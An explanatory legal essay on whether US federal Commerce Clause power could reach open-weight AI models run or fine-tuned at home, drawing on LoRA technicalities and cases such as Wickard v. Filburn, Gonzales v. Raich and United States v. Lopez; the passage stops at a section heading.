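# Could US federal law reach open-weight AI models run and fine-tuned at home?

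## What is a locally run model, and where would Congress get the power to regulate it?

An open-weight AI model is one whose trained parameters, called weights, anyone can download and run. More than half of the general-purpose models on the market in 2025 were open-weight, according to the OECD's *Balancing innovation, transparency and risk in open-weight models*. Someone who has downloaded such a model can run it on a home computer without an internet connection, retrain it on private data and keep the result, all without selling or sending anything to anyone.

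US federal law can reach people who run and fine-tune open-weight models at home only if the Constitution gives Congress a power that covers what they do. The obvious source is the Commerce Clause, which lets Congress "regulate Commerce with foreign Nations, and among the several States". The Supreme Court has let Congress regulate crops that people grew at home for themselves, and the same reasoning might extend to software, even though private computing at home is neither foreign nor interstate and doesn't appear to be commerce. How far the reasoning extends depends partly on what a home user's computer does and where the things it uses come from.

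### Weights and local use

A language model is a network of simple calculating units, and each weight is a number that sets the strength of one connection between them. During training, an algorithm adjusts the weights when the model makes mistakes, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 experts. The finished model is essentially a very long list of numbers.

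The list can be fairly small. In *The Illusion of Local Privacy*, Ibrahim, Ikram and Salama (2026) tested four open-weight models with 4 to 14 billion parameters, and the files ran from about 2.8 to 9 gigabytes. Much of the reason they are so small is quantization, which means storing each weight with fewer bits. At 16 bits per weight, a common higher-precision format, the largest model would need 28 gigabytes instead of 9.

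To run a model, the user needs the model's weights file and a program that can do the arithmetic. In *Open at the Edge, Captured at the Center*, Lee, Li and Widder (2026) studied llama.cpp, a free program that popular desktop applications such as Ollama and LM Studio rely on. The program loads the weights into memory and calculates one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. For many home workloads, moving billions of weights from memory to the processor takes longer than the calculation itself, so an ordinary processor and memory can often handle a smaller model.

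Local use means running a model on hardware the user controls, without sending requests to a company's servers. With a cloud chatbot, the user's text goes to the provider, whose machines run the model. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) makes the same distinction between "local" and "API-based" inference (inference means running a trained model).

People already use locally run models for research. *Agentic coding without the cloud* (2026) describes using open-weight models to write data-preparation scripts for long-running population studies. This sent no data to outside services and had no per-query fees, but the best models needed high-end consumer hardware. *Generative Artificial Intelligence (GenAI) to convert images of queuing networks* (2026) describes a process for turning such images into working simulations, and an informal check confirmed that the whole process would run on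 a desktop with a gaming graphics card.

### Fine-tuning and training at home

Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on new data. It changes the model's behavior and costs far less than training from scratch. The straightforward method updates every weight, which takes more graphics memory than most households have. *Low-Rank Adaptation Redux for Large Models* (Li, Zhang and Giannakis, 2026) gives a rule of thumb of about 16 gigabytes per billion parameters, so a modest 8-billion-parameter model would need about 128 gigabytes.

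Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, gets around this. The weights sit in large tables, or matrices. Take one such matrix W, with m rows and n columns. Full fine-tuning changes all m × n numbers in it. LoRA leaves W frozen and trains two thin matrices, X (m rows, r columns) and Y (n rows, r columns), where r is small. The adapted model then uses

W + XYᵀ

in place of W, and the user has trained only (m + n) × r numbers. If m and n are both 4,096 and r is 8, that is 65,536 numbers instead of about 16.8 million, a 256th as many. With this method, Li and colleagues report, individuals can fine-tune a 7-billion-parameter model on one consumer graphics card with 24 gigabytes of memory. A variant called QLoRA also compresses the frozen weights to 4 bits each, and *Learning from Mutants* (2026) cites a 65-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on a single 48-gigabyte card.

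Fine-tuning a model at home can produce an adapter, a file often only 1 or 2 percent of the model's size. The user can store it separately, swap it for another or merge it into the weights. By file size, the fine-tuned model is almost entirely the one its owner downloaded, plus a small addition made at home. In a dispute over Congress's power to regulate it, a lawyer could emphasize either the downloaded model or the addition.

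The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates that training a leading general-purpose system from scratch now costs hundreds of millions of dollars. A home user with one graphics card can build only a much smaller model, suited to a narrow task or to learning how training works.

### What stays in the house

The computation, prompts and answers all stay at home, and any adapter or newly trained weights remain on the owner's disk unless the owner sends them somewhere.

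The inputs, however, usually come through interstate commerce. Most users download their weights from a distributor such as Hugging Face, the dominant hosting site for open models. They download the software too, and hobbyists now do a smaller share of its development. Lee and colleagues found that individual contributors' share of accepted changes to llama.cpp fell from roughly 65 percent in its early quarters to about 30 percent by 2026, as companies and the core team took over more of the work. The founding team joined Hugging Face in February 2026. The chips come from firms such as Nvidia, Apple and Intel, and the electricity usually comes from a grid that crosses state lines, though a house with solar panels might be an exception.

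A locally run model can also be less private than it sounds. On July 4, 2026, Ibrahim and colleagues counted 32,723 Ollama installations that anyone on the internet could reach. An owner who leaves a model open to strangers, knowingly or not, has a weaker claim that its use stays within the home.

Four cases cover most of the ground between a private conversation and a public release.

| Case | What happens at home | What came from outside | What leaves |
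|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Offline use of a downloaded model | Running the model | Weights, software, chips, usually power | Nothing |
| 2. A private fine-tune, never shared | Running and retraining the model | The same, and perhaps training data | Nothing |
| 3. A small model trained from scratch | All of the training and running | Software, chips, usually power, perhaps data | Nothing |
| 4. A fine-tune uploaded for others | Retraining the model | The same as for a private fine-tune | The adapter or the full weights |

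### Why Congress needs a listed power

Every federal statute has to rest on at least one of the powers the Constitution lists for Congress. In *United States v. Lopez* (1995), the Supreme Court struck down a federal ban on guns near schools. Chief Justice William Rehnquist began with James Madison's description of federal powers as "few and defined" and those left to the states as "numerous and indefinite".

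State legislatures hold the police power, a general authority to regulate conduct for health, safety and welfare. Ohio could therefore forbid its residents to fine-tune models for writing malicious software, and it would not need to cite a clause of the US Constitution as authority. The ban would still be subject to individual rights and to any conflicting federal law. Congress could pass the same ban only under a power the Constitution grants it.

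Congress might rely on its power to regulate commerce or on its power to tax, which it has sometimes used to support registration rules and bans. The Necessary and Proper Clause lets Congress pass laws that help carry out its listed powers, but it cannot support a statute alone. The clause's reach is in dispute. The Department of Justice (2026) has asked the Supreme Court whether the federal ban on distilling spirits at home is necessary and proper to the collection of taxes. The justices agreed on October 19, 2026 to hear the case, and the home distillers' brief is due on January 13, 2027 (Supreme Court docket, *Department of Justice v. McNutt*, 2026).

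### Three routes through the Commerce Clause

The Supreme Court has identified three categories that Congress may regulate under the Commerce Clause. The first is the channels of interstate commerce. The nonpartisan Congressional Research Service's *Congress's Authority to Regulate Interstate Commerce* (2021) lists telecommunication networks among these channels, along with highways, railroads and airspace. Congress may also keep people from using a channel to do harm, even where the harm is not commerce. A federal appeals court, for example, upheld the prosecution of a man who traveled the interstate highways to burn churches in four states.

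Congress can also regulate the instrumentalities of commerce, such as aircraft and trains, and the people and things that move in interstate commerce. Federal laws against destroying aircraft and stealing from interstate shipments rest on this power.

The last and most contested category covers activities that substantially affect interstate commerce, even if they are wholly local.

Uploading a fine-tune for others (case 4) is easy to reach under federal law because the file travels over a telecommunication network. Congress could regulate the upload as a use of a channel of interstate commerce, whether or not it could regulate the retraining. It could regulate the original download on similar grounds, which would cover both Hugging Face and anyone who fetches a model.

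Congress's power over interstate channels is weaker once the file has arrived. Someone who runs or fine-tunes a downloaded model offline is not using an interstate channel. The government could reply that the weights and the graphics card once moved in interstate commerce. Congress used the same reasoning after *Lopez*, when it rewrote the school-gun ban to cover guns that have moved in or otherwise affect interstate commerce. Under this requirement, called a jurisdictional element, the prosecution must prove the interstate link in each case. The Congressional Research Service notes that lower courts have generally upheld the rewritten ban, but the Supreme Court has not revisited it.

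The argument fits a downloaded model better than one trained from scratch at home (case 3), which has never crossed state lines. To reach the home trainer this way, the government would have to rely on the chip or the training data having crossed them. A federal rule on privately running, retraining or building a model, as opposed to acquiring or sharing one, would therefore rely most on Congress's power over activities that substantially affect interstate commerce.

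### Adding up small acts

Under the aggregation principle, Congress may regulate a trivial local act if all acts of its class, taken together, substantially affect interstate commerce. One person's offline chatbot could therefore fall within Congress's power even though it has no measurable effect on the national economy. The Supreme Court applied the principle in 1942 to wheat grown for use on the farm and in 2005 to home-grown marijuana.

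Much depends on how a court defines the class of activities, meaning the group of acts whose effects it adds together. "Private use of AI models" is a large class that could plausibly affect a national market, while the total effect of "hobbyists training tiny models for their own amusement" may be close to nothing. The government will therefore argue for a wide definition, and a challenger for a narrow one.

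Courts also defer to Congress on whether the combined acts affect commerce. In *Gonzales v. Raich* (2005), the marijuana decision, Justice John Paul Stevens wrote that a judge need not find that they do in fact, only that Congress had a rational basis for thinking so. A home user with a careful economic study showing no effect could therefore still lose, if a reasonable legislator might have believed otherwise. Congress also does not normally have to write findings into the statute, though Stevens made an exception for special concerns such as free speech, which could matter for software that produces text.

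The form of the statute also matters. Congress may regulate local acts as part of a comprehensive scheme, meaning a broad federal regulation of a national market, if exempting them would undercut the whole. The standard example is the Controlled Substances Act, the statute at issue in *Raich*. It governs the making, distribution and possession of listed drugs, so its ban on home-grown marijuana was one part of a much larger system. The school-gun ban in *Lopez* was a short criminal provision that didn't belong to such a system. On that reasoning, a stand-alone ban on home fine-tuning would be more open to constitutional challenge than the same ban inside a statute that regulated the development, distribution and use of AI models generally.

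A facial challenge attacks a law as a whole, as the defendant did in *Lopez*. An as-applied challenge claims only that the law cannot cover particular conduct. The patients in *Raich* brought an as-applied challenge, conceding that the drug statute was valid but asking for an exemption for medical marijuana grown and used within one state. The Court refused, holding that judges may not exempt trivial instances of a class of activity that Congress can validly regulate. Against a comprehensive scheme, an as-applied challenge can therefore be harder to win than a facial one, even though it asks for less.

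### Power, rights and enforcement

Congress may lack the power to pass a rule even if the rule violates no one's rights. A federal ban on home fine-tuning might infringe no right and still fail because no listed power supports it, but a state could then enact the same ban. If the ban violated freedom of speech, the states could not enact it either. The patients in *Raich* made both kinds of claim, arguing that the drug law exceeded the commerce power and that it denied them due process. The Supreme Court ruled on the commerce power claim.

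Even if Congress has a power, using it may not be wise, as Stevens pointed out. Much of the US debate over AI regulation is about another question, whether the rules should be federal or state. Kevin Frazier argues in *A First Principles Resolution to Distribution of AI Policy Authority* that developing the most advanced models is a national matter and that uses within a state suit state regulation. He criticizes state laws whose effects reach other states, and does not address whether Congress could regulate a model that never leaves one house.

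Enforcement would also be difficult. Developers cannot recall open weights after release, users can more easily strip out safeguards, and no company monitors what happens on a private machine. Investigators would generally need the machine itself. It might hold evidence, since Ibrahim and colleagues showed that desktop applications can keep users' prompts on disk in readable form, but searching a home computer raises its own constitutional questions.

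A rule that is hard to enforce can still be constitutional. In *Raich*, the difficulty helped the government. Officers could not readily tell marijuana grown at home from marijuana grown elsewhere, so the Court found it reasonable for Congress to forbid both. The government could try the same argument about two identical copies of a model, one kept at home and one in circulation.

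## How did wheat and marijuana grown at home come under federal law?

*Wickard v. Filburn* (1942), a dispute over 239 bushels of wheat on an Ohio farm, was the first Supreme Court decision to let Congress regulate production when the producer meant none of the product for interstate commerce. In 2005 the Court relied on it to let the government enforce a federal marijuana ban against two patients who used the drug at home. These two cases are the closest precedents for a federal rule on what people make and use at home.

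### Filburn's quota

Roscoe Filburn kept dairy cattle and poultry and sold milk and eggs. Every fall he sowed some winter wheat. He usually sold part of the harvest, fed part to his animals, ground some into flour for the household and kept the rest for seed.

Under the Agricultural Adjustment Act of 1938, the Secretary of Agriculture set a national wheat acreage each year and divided it among states, counties and individual farms. Congress wanted to keep surplus wheat off the market so that prices would not collapse. When the expected supply was more than 35 percent above a normal year's consumption and exports, the Secretary also had to impose marketing quotas, unless more than a third of the farmers voting opposed them. In 1941, 81 percent voted in favor.

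Filburn's wheat allotment was 11.1 acres, but he sowed 23. The 11.9 extra acres yielded 239 bushels, and the penalty of 49 cents a bushel came to $117.11. He could have avoided it by storing the extra wheat, handing it over to the government, or cutting it for hay before threshing. He still owed the penalty if he used the threshed grain on the farm. Congress had defined marketing to include feeding wheat to animals if the farmer sold the animals or their products, and the penalty applied to all the excess wheat whether or not he meant to sell any of it.

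When Filburn planted, the quota exempted farms whose wheat acreage would normally yield less than 200 bushels, or about ten acres at his farm's normal yield. In May 1941, before he harvested, Congress changed the threshold to fifteen acres, but his acreage exceeded both limits.

### How one farm's wheat came to count

The justices had a summary of the wheat economy that both sides had agreed on. Exports had fallen from more than 25 percent of production in the 1920s to less than 10 percent in the decade ending in 1940. The surplus tied up railroad cars, and some grain elevators turned wheat away. In 1941 farmers who cooperated with the federal program got about $1.16 a bushel, while the world price was 40 cents. Growers in Washington State sold 90 percent of their wheat, by value, but those in Wisconsin sold only 29 percent.

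The most important figure was for wheat used on the farms where it was grown. The amount varied by more than 20 percent of average production, more than any other part of national wheat use. (The 20 percent is the size of the variation, not the share of the crop that stayed on farms.) People ate and sowed about the same amount every year, so most of the variation presumably came from feeding animals.

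Filburn argued that growing and consuming wheat were local activities whose effect on interstate commerce was at most "indirect". Earlier decisions had sometimes placed production, manufacturing and mining outside Congress's power on that ground. Justice Robert Jackson, writing for a unanimous Court, rejected such labels as the test. He wrote that Congress could regulate an activity with a substantial economic effect on interstate commerce, even if the activity was local and not itself commerce.

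Jackson explained how wheat that never left a farm could have such an effect. Congress may regulate the prices of goods in interstate commerce, so it may also regulate practices that affect those prices. Congress wanted the price of wheat to rise, and home-grown wheat could hold it down in two ways. If the price rose, farmers might sell wheat they had planned to keep, and the extra supply would push the price down again. Even if they sold none, they would buy less wheat because they had grown their own. In that sense, Jackson wrote, home-grown wheat "competes with wheat in commerce".

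Filburn's 239 bushels could not move a national price by either route. But if 100,000 farmers had each used that much of their own wheat instead of buying it, market demand would have fallen by 23.9 million bushels. Under what is called the aggregation principle, Jackson held that Congress may regulate a contribution that is "trivial by itself" if it is far from trivial when added to those of many others in the same position.

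Jackson never calculated how much home-grown wheat lowered the price. He inferred a substantial influence from its volume and variability, and found that Congress could properly have thought exempting it would defeat the Act's purpose. He declined to judge the policy, despite the complaint that it forced some farmers to buy wheat they could grow, for the benefit of specialized growers. He replied that regulation commonly helps some people at others' expense and that Congress should settle such conflicts. He also found no denial of due process, partly because the same program let Filburn sell wheat far above the world price.

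### Loan sharks and the class of activities

In *Perez v. United States* (1971), the Supreme Court applied similar reasoning to a crime. Perez had lent $1,000 to the owner of a new butcher shop, who was to repay $1,470 over 14 weeks. Perez kept raising the payments and threatened to put the man in the hospital. A jury convicted Perez under a federal law against extortionate lending. The prosecutors did not have to prove that his loans had any connection with interstate commerce.

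Justice William O. Douglas, writing for eight of the nine justices, upheld the conviction. Congress had reports that loan sharking was a major source of revenue for organized crime and took more than $350 million a year from the poor. It could therefore regulate the whole class of extortionate loans, including Perez's. Stevens later cited *Perez* in *Raich* to support the principles that courts may not "excise, as trivial, individual instances" of a class within federal power and that Congress need not make detailed findings before it legislates.

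Justice Potter Stewart, the only dissenter, thought the argument could cover any crime. He pointed out that interstate business suffers from shoplifting too, and he could find no rational distinction between loan sharking and other local crimes. The Court later struck down two federal laws on local guns and violence, in *Lopez* and *United States v. Morrison* (2000), but it left *Perez* in place.

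### Two patients and six plants

California legalized medical marijuana in 1996. Angel Raich and Diane Monson, who both had serious illnesses, used it after their doctors had tried many conventional medicines without success. Raich's doctor believed that stopping could kill her. Monson grew her own plants, and Raich got hers free from two caregivers.

On August 15, 2002, county deputies and federal drug agents came to Monson's home. The county officials concluded that she was obeying California law, according to the majority opinion, which FindLaw reprints. After a three-hour standoff, the federal agents still seized and destroyed all six of her plants.

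The agents were enforcing the Controlled Substances Act of 1970, which sorts drugs into five schedules with different controls. Companies that make drugs with accepted medical uses have to register, keep records and stay within production quotas. Congress had put marijuana in Schedule I, for drugs with a high potential for abuse and no accepted medical use. Growing or possessing it was a crime outside approved research.

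The women sued, and a federal appeals court sided with them. It treated their conduct as a separate class of activities, different in kind from drug trafficking: growing and possessing marijuana within one state, without selling it, for personal medical use on a doctor's advice and under state law. The Supreme Court disagreed, six to three, in *Gonzales v. Raich*. Justice John Paul Stevens wrote for five justices, and Justice Antonin Scalia agreed only with the result.

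### The majority's reasoning

Stevens read *Wickard* to mean that Congress may regulate local, noncommercial activity if it concludes that leaving that class of activity unregulated would undercut its regulation of the interstate market in the commodity. This reading fits the end of Jackson's opinion, where he said home-grown wheat threatened to defeat the federal price program, but it gives less weight to his earlier explanation of how the wheat affected the price.

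On this reading, marijuana looked much like wheat. It is fungible, meaning that one ounce can replace another wherever it was grown. It also had a large interstate market, though an illegal one. The White House estimated that Americans spent $10.5 billion on marijuana in 2000. Strong demand was likely to draw home-grown marijuana into that market, just as rising prices might have led Filburn to sell his wheat. This movement from a permitted use to an illegal market is called diversion.

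California's rules made it plausible that medical marijuana would be diverted. The state let patients keep eight ounces, but cities could allow more, and Oakland allowed three pounds. Raich used 2.5 ounces a week, so Oakland's limit let her hold about 19 weeks' supply. Stevens thought it obvious that some patients' excess would reach recreational users. At least eight other states had also authorized medical marijuana.

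Stevens concluded that Congress could rationally believe that exempting home-grown marijuana would leave a "gaping hole" in the Controlled Substances Act, because local drugs are hard to tell from interstate ones and might be diverted to the illegal market. The wheat law was meant to support a market and the marijuana law to abolish one, but he saw no constitutional difference, since the power to regulate commerce includes the power to prohibit it.

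The patients relied on *Lopez* and *Morrison*, where the Court had stressed that the regulated conduct was not economic. Stevens answered that the activities covered by the drug law were "quintessentially economic", citing a 1966 edition of Webster's dictionary that defined economics as "the production, distribution, and consumption of commodities". Under that definition, growing a plant and smoking it is economic activity even if nobody pays for anything.

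Stevens then rejected each distinction the appeals court had drawn between the patients and other growers. Their medical purpose did not put them beyond Congress's reach, because the Act regulates the medical use of drugs throughout. California's approval did not either, because a state cannot reduce federal power by legalizing something. Growing and using marijuana at home without selling it did not exempt them, because *Wickard* had already allowed Congress to regulate home production. Congress could have exempted medical users, but he held that the Constitution did not require it to.

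The class was therefore the one Congress defined in the statute. A court that accepts this will rarely find a class too small to matter, because plaintiffs can't narrow it by describing themselves more specifically.

### Evidence in 1942, deference in 2005

The patients pointed out that *Wickard* had a factual record linking home consumption to the national market, while their case did not. Stevens agreed about *Wickard* but relied on the findings in the drug law. There, Congress stated that local distribution and possession add to interstate traffic, and that controlling local drug activity is essential to controlling interstate traffic. The findings contain no figures and cover controlled substances in general. Stevens thought it impractical to demand separate findings for marijuana when Congress had put 80 other substances in Schedule I in the same statute.

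The rational basis test did not require proof of the effect, so to win on this point, the patients would have had to show that Congress could not reasonably have believed the effect existed.

McGoldrick argues in *The Commerce Clause, The Preposition, and the Rational Basis Test* that *Raich* abandoned the substantial effects test that the Court had used since 1937. He thinks judges should ask, in a practical, fact-based way, whether local activity actually has a substantial impact on interstate commerce. He writes that the rational basis test belongs in due process and equal protection cases, and that using it in Commerce Clause cases virtually lets Congress define its own powers.

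McGoldrick is right that Jackson and Stevens took different approaches, but deference to Congress predates Stevens's opinion. As McGoldrick acknowledges, the Court had used the rational basis test in commerce cases since at least 1964, when it upheld a federal ban on racial discrimination in restaurants. Jackson had also left some room for Congress's judgment. *Raich* reached the Court on a request for a preliminary injunction, before any trial, so there had been little chance to gather evidence about the market.

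### Scalia's other route

Scalia thought the usual account of the commerce power was misleading. He wrote that Congress's power over local activities that merely affect interstate commerce comes from the Necessary and Proper Clause. In his view, the Commerce Clause alone cannot give Congress that power because these activities, unlike highways, aircraft and goods in transit, are not part of interstate commerce.

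It follows that Congress can regulate a local activity that isn't economic and doesn't substantially affect interstate commerce, if it must control that activity to make its regulation of an interstate market effective. Scalia's example was *United States v. Darby*, a 1941 case on wages and hours. The Court let Congress require employers to keep records even of local transactions because the records helped to enforce the interstate rules, and nobody had to show that record-keeping itself affected commerce.

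Scalia accepted that simply possessing marijuana is not economic activity, so his argument did not depend on the dictionary definition of "economics". He thought Congress could forbid possession anyway, because home-grown marijuana was "never more than an instant from the interstate market" and officers could not tell it from other marijuana.

Scalia's approach has its own limits. Congress must actually be regulating an interstate market, its regulation of local activity must be reasonably adapted to that end, and the regulation must not violate other constitutional principles, such as state sovereignty. *Brief of Amicus Curiae Center for Individual Rights in Support of Petitioner* (Rosman, Kruckenberg and colleagues, 2026) treats Scalia's opinion as the strongest argument for the result in *Raich* and would confine the decision to contraband markets. Scalia's reasoning is broader, because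 he used *Wickard*, which concerned a legal product, wheat, as an example of the same power.

### The dissents

Justice Sandra Day O'Connor, joined in most of her opinion by Chief Justice William Rehnquist and Justice Clarence Thomas, thought the majority had rewarded Congress for writing broad laws. If a stand-alone ban on guns near schools is invalid but the same ban inside a larger statute is valid, she argued, then *Lopez* is only "a drafting guide". Scalia replied that a rule in a larger statute is valid only if Congress needs it to make its interstate regulation work. Stevens saw no sign that Congress had written the drug law broadly to evade limits on its power. Neither explained how a court that asks only for a rational basis would detect such an evasion.

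She also called the majority's definition of economic activity "breathtaking". Most things people buy have an equivalent they can make or do for themselves. Home care replaces daycare, charades replaces a movie ticket, and a windowsill garden replaces a trip to the supermarket. If Congress may regulate whatever reduces demand for a market good, she argued, it may regulate nearly everything.

O'Connor agreed that a court must look beyond the individual litigants, because otherwise anyone could win by showing that their own effect was tiny. But she wanted to define the class by objective markers, and found them in federal and state laws that already distinguished medical from recreational drug use. She would have considered only people who grew marijuana for their own medical use, and the evidence about them was thin. Registered patients were less than 0.05 percent of the population in Alaska,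 Hawaii and Oregon. The government estimated that California had more than 100,000 medical users, but did not say what share of the national market they accounted for. She contrasted the "real numbers" in *Wickard* with the "bare declarations" in the drug law.

O'Connor added that *Wickard* had not covered anything like a home cook's herb garden, because Congress had exempted small farms. (She put the exemption at six acres when Filburn harvested, but the *Wickard* footnote she cited gives fifteen.) Stevens answered that Congress's choice not to regulate small farms showed nothing about its power to do so. That is a fair reply, but it doesn't answer her narrower point that Filburn ran a commercial farm, so the Court in 1942 did not have to decide about someone who grew a few plants and had no business.

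She also noted that neither the patients' marijuana nor the supplies for growing it had ever been in the stream of commerce, which she thought highly unusual among the substances covered by the Act.

Thomas went further in a separate dissent. If Congress could regulate marijuana that nobody had bought, sold or moved across a state line, he argued, it could regulate "virtually anything". In his view, when the Constitution was written, commerce meant trade and the transport that goes with it, not farming or manufacturing. He called the substantial effects test "rootless and malleable", partly because a court can change the result by widening the class of activities it considers.

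Thomas accepted that the Necessary and Proper Clause might justify a general ban on local marijuana growing, but not applying that ban to patients, who formed a distinct group under state supervision. He thought a law was necessary only if it had an "obvious, simple, and direct relation" to the regulation of interstate commerce, and that a reasonable connection wasn't enough. Even if some medical marijuana left the state programs, he could not see how it would affect a market worth billions of dollars. He also thought the law must be proper, which ruled out using the clause to take over the states' police power.

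### What a law needs to pass under *Raich*

Stevens did not set out a formal test, but the facts he relied on make a usable checklist. A federal rule on home activity is on firm ground if it meets all of these conditions:

1. There is an interstate market, lawful or unlawful, in what people make or use at home.
2. Congress regulates that market through a comprehensive scheme, and the rule on home activity is part of it.
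3. The home activity is economic in the dictionary sense: people are producing, distributing or consuming a commodity.
4. The home product is fungible with the one on the market, so that it can take its place or officers cannot tell the two apart.
5. The home product is likely to affect the market, either because some of it will be diverted there or because people who have it will buy less.
6. Congress has a rational basis for believing that exempting the whole class would undercut the scheme. Findings help, but the law does not need them.
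7. No special concern, such as the protection of free speech, calls for particular findings.

A law that misses one condition may still be upheld. Scalia's reasoning doesn't require the activity to be economic or to have a substantial effect on the market. But both he and Stevens required a real scheme of interstate regulation that the exemption would undercut, so that condition is the hardest to do without. Because Stevens had five votes, lower courts have to follow his version unless the Supreme Court changes it. Alt, Grossman and Shapiro asked the Court to do so in *Petition for Writ of Certiorari* (2026), on behalf of an Ohio man who wants to distill whiskey at home.

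## Where does the aggregation principle stop?

O'Connor warned in *Raich* that the majority's reasoning would let Congress regulate nearly everything. But the Supreme Court has found limits to the aggregation principle three times since the 1930s, in cases about guns near schools, violence against women and a duty to buy health insurance. It has overruled none of these decisions, and judges still disagree about how to reconcile them with *Raich*.

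### Guns near schools

In March 1992 Alfonso Lopez, a senior at a San Antonio high school, came to class with a concealed .38-caliber handgun and five bullets. Texas charged him under state law but dropped the case the next day, when federal prosecutors charged him under the Gun-Free School Zones Act of 1990. The act made it a crime to knowingly possess a gun within 1,000 feet of a school. Lopez got six months in prison.

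The government defended the Act by arguing that guns in schools affect the economy. It said that violent crime is expensive, that insurance spreads the cost across the country, and that people avoid traveling to places they think are unsafe. It also said that guns disrupt teaching, and that badly taught children become less productive workers.

In *United States v. Lopez* (1995), the Court rejected this reasoning by five votes to four. Rehnquist's main objection was that it had no stopping point. Under it, Congress could regulate any violent crime, as well as marriage, divorce, child custody and what schools teach, since all of these affect national productivity. To accept it, he wrote, the Court would have to "pile inference upon inference" until the commerce power became a general police power.

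Rehnquist also noted that possessing a gun near a school was not economic activity, and that the ban was not an essential part of a larger regulation of economic activity. He added that prosecutors did not have to prove a link to interstate commerce and that Congress had made no findings about one. He did not say how much weight each point carried. He described the earlier aggregation cases, including *Wickard*, as concerning activities that "arise out of or are connected with a commercial transaction". Filburn's wheat fits that description because he fed it to animals whose milk he sold. Lopez had told the police that he was to get $40 for delivering the gun, but this did not matter because the Act punished possession for any reason.

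Justice Stephen Breyer, writing for the four dissenters, thought the connection between schooling and the economy was obvious and well documented. He would have asked only whether Congress could rationally have found that connection, which is close to the question Justice Stevens asked ten years later in *Raich*.

A stand-alone federal crime of possessing something is vulnerable under *Lopez* if the government can defend it only by the social cost of what people might do with the thing. A ban on keeping a model fine-tuned to write malicious code would have this problem if it were justified by the cost of cybercrime. The government would need fewer steps to connect possession to interstate commerce than it did in *Lopez*, since attacks on computer networks often hit interstate businesses directly. But it would still be relying on later crimes, and most people who keep such a model might never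 commit one.

### Violence and the limits of evidence

Congress could have supplied the missing findings, but *United States v. Morrison* (2000) showed that they might not help much. Christy Brzonkala, a student at Virginia Tech, said that two football players raped her in 1994. She sued them under the Violence Against Women Act, which let victims of gender-motivated violence sue their attackers in federal court.

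Congress held four years of hearings before it passed the Act. It found that fear of violence kept women from traveling and from working for interstate businesses, and that the violence lowered productivity and raised medical costs. Justice David Souter, in dissent, cited an estimate that domestic violence cost $5 billion to $10 billion a year in health care, criminal justice and other social costs. Thirty-six states supported the law, so it was hard to describe it as an intrusion on state authority.

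The same five justices struck it down. Rehnquist, again writing for the majority, held that the findings were not enough because they traced each crime to its distant effects on commerce, a method the Court had rejected in *Lopez*. That method would let Congress regulate murder, or any other violent crime with a large enough total effect. Congress could not regulate noneconomic violent crime, he wrote, solely because of its total effect on interstate commerce.

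Rehnquist declined to adopt a flat rule against adding up the effects of noneconomic activity, but noted that the Court had so far upheld regulation of local activity only when that activity was economic. Breyer, dissenting again, doubted that judges could separate economic from noneconomic activity, and asked which kind a mugger engages in when he robs for money. In *Perez* (1971), the Court had allowed Congress to regulate loan sharking, a violent trade plainly run for profit.

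After *Morrison*, the government would need to show that a law reaching privately run models regulated economic activity, or that controlling private use was an essential part of regulating a market. Proof that the models cause serious harm would not by itself give Congress power over them.

### Ordering people to buy

In the Affordable Care Act of 2010, Congress required most Americans to have health insurance or make a payment with their taxes. The Act also required insurers to accept sick customers at standard prices, which gave healthy people a reason to wait until they fell ill to buy insurance. Hospitals were already passing on the cost of treating uninsured patients who could not pay, about $43 billion in 2008. Congress estimated that this added more than $1,000 a year to the average insured family's premiums.

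In *National Federation of Independent Business v. Sebelius* (2012), the government argued that decisions not to buy health insurance, taken together, substantially affected interstate commerce. Chief Justice John Roberts did not dispute the effect, but he wrote that the power to regulate commerce "presupposes the existence of commercial activity to be regulated", and people without insurance were not engaged in any. If a failure to buy were enough, he reasoned, Congress could order people to buy vegetables, because poor diets raise everyone's medical costs. He noted that Filburn, by contrast, had at least been growing wheat.

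The government also argued, relying partly on *Raich*, that the duty to buy insurance was an essential part of the insurance reforms. Roberts rejected this too. He reasoned that Congress in *Raich* was regulating people who already grew or possessed marijuana, whereas the duty to buy insurance would bring people under Congress's power who were otherwise outside it. A comprehensive scheme can therefore justify regulating local activity, but not compelling people to take part in a market.

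Four other justices reached the same conclusion about the commerce power in a joint dissent. Roberts joined the remaining four to uphold the payment as a tax. Some lawyers say the commerce ruling was unnecessary to the result and does not bind lower courts. But Roberts described it as a holding in a part of his opinion that four other justices joined.

The decision is little help to someone who runs or fine-tunes a model, because that person is already doing something. Congress could attach conditions to the activity without compelling anyone to start it. A law ordering every computer owner to buy monitoring software, including people who had never run a model, would be much harder to defend.

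### Two meanings of "economic"

Rehnquist's account of economic activity in *Lopez* is hard to reconcile with Stevens's in *Raich*. Diane Monson's six cannabis plants were not connected with a commercial transaction in any ordinary sense, but growing them met the dictionary definition that Stevens adopted.

The change partly reflects which justices were in the majority. The four dissenters in *Lopez* and *Morrison* made up most of the *Raich* majority, and Justice Anthony Kennedy, who had voted with Rehnquist in both earlier cases, joined them. Stevens distinguished those cases as facial challenges, whereas Raich and Monson had brought an as-applied one. He did not claim to be narrowing the earlier decisions.

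On a broad reading, Stevens's test in *Raich* is the general rule for local activity, whatever the commodity. The limits in *Lopez* and *Morrison* then apply only to laws that are not part of regulating an interstate market. Rehnquist left room in *Lopez* for local rules that are essential to a larger regulation, which supports this reading. *Wickard* also supports it, since that case concerned a legal crop.

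On the narrow reading, *Raich* applies only to schemes in which Congress is trying to suppress a national market altogether. The Center for Individual Rights, a public-interest law firm, has urged this view on the Court. The view has some basis in *Raich*, where Stevens and Scalia both noted that officers cannot tell local marijuana from interstate supplies. In a lawful market, officers could tell them apart by labels, licenses or records. The joint dissenters in *Sebelius* read *Raich* similarly, explaining that a ban on growing and possession was the only practicable way to enforce the ban on interstate trade.

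The broad reading more accurately describes what the Court held in 2005. The narrow one is a proposal for the justices, who would have to explain *Wickard*, which did not involve contraband. They could limit *Wickard* to its facts, a commercial farm and a record showing how much home-grown wheat affected the market. A rule covering a lawful product would then need real evidence of that kind. The choice of reading matters for AI because the national market in models is lawful, and Congress has not tried to abolish it.

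The Americans for Prosperity Foundation (2025), a conservative advocacy group, filed a brief asking the Court to overrule *Raich* outright, arguing that the rational basis test gives Congress almost unlimited authority over local conduct.

### Robbers, shell companies and legal marijuana

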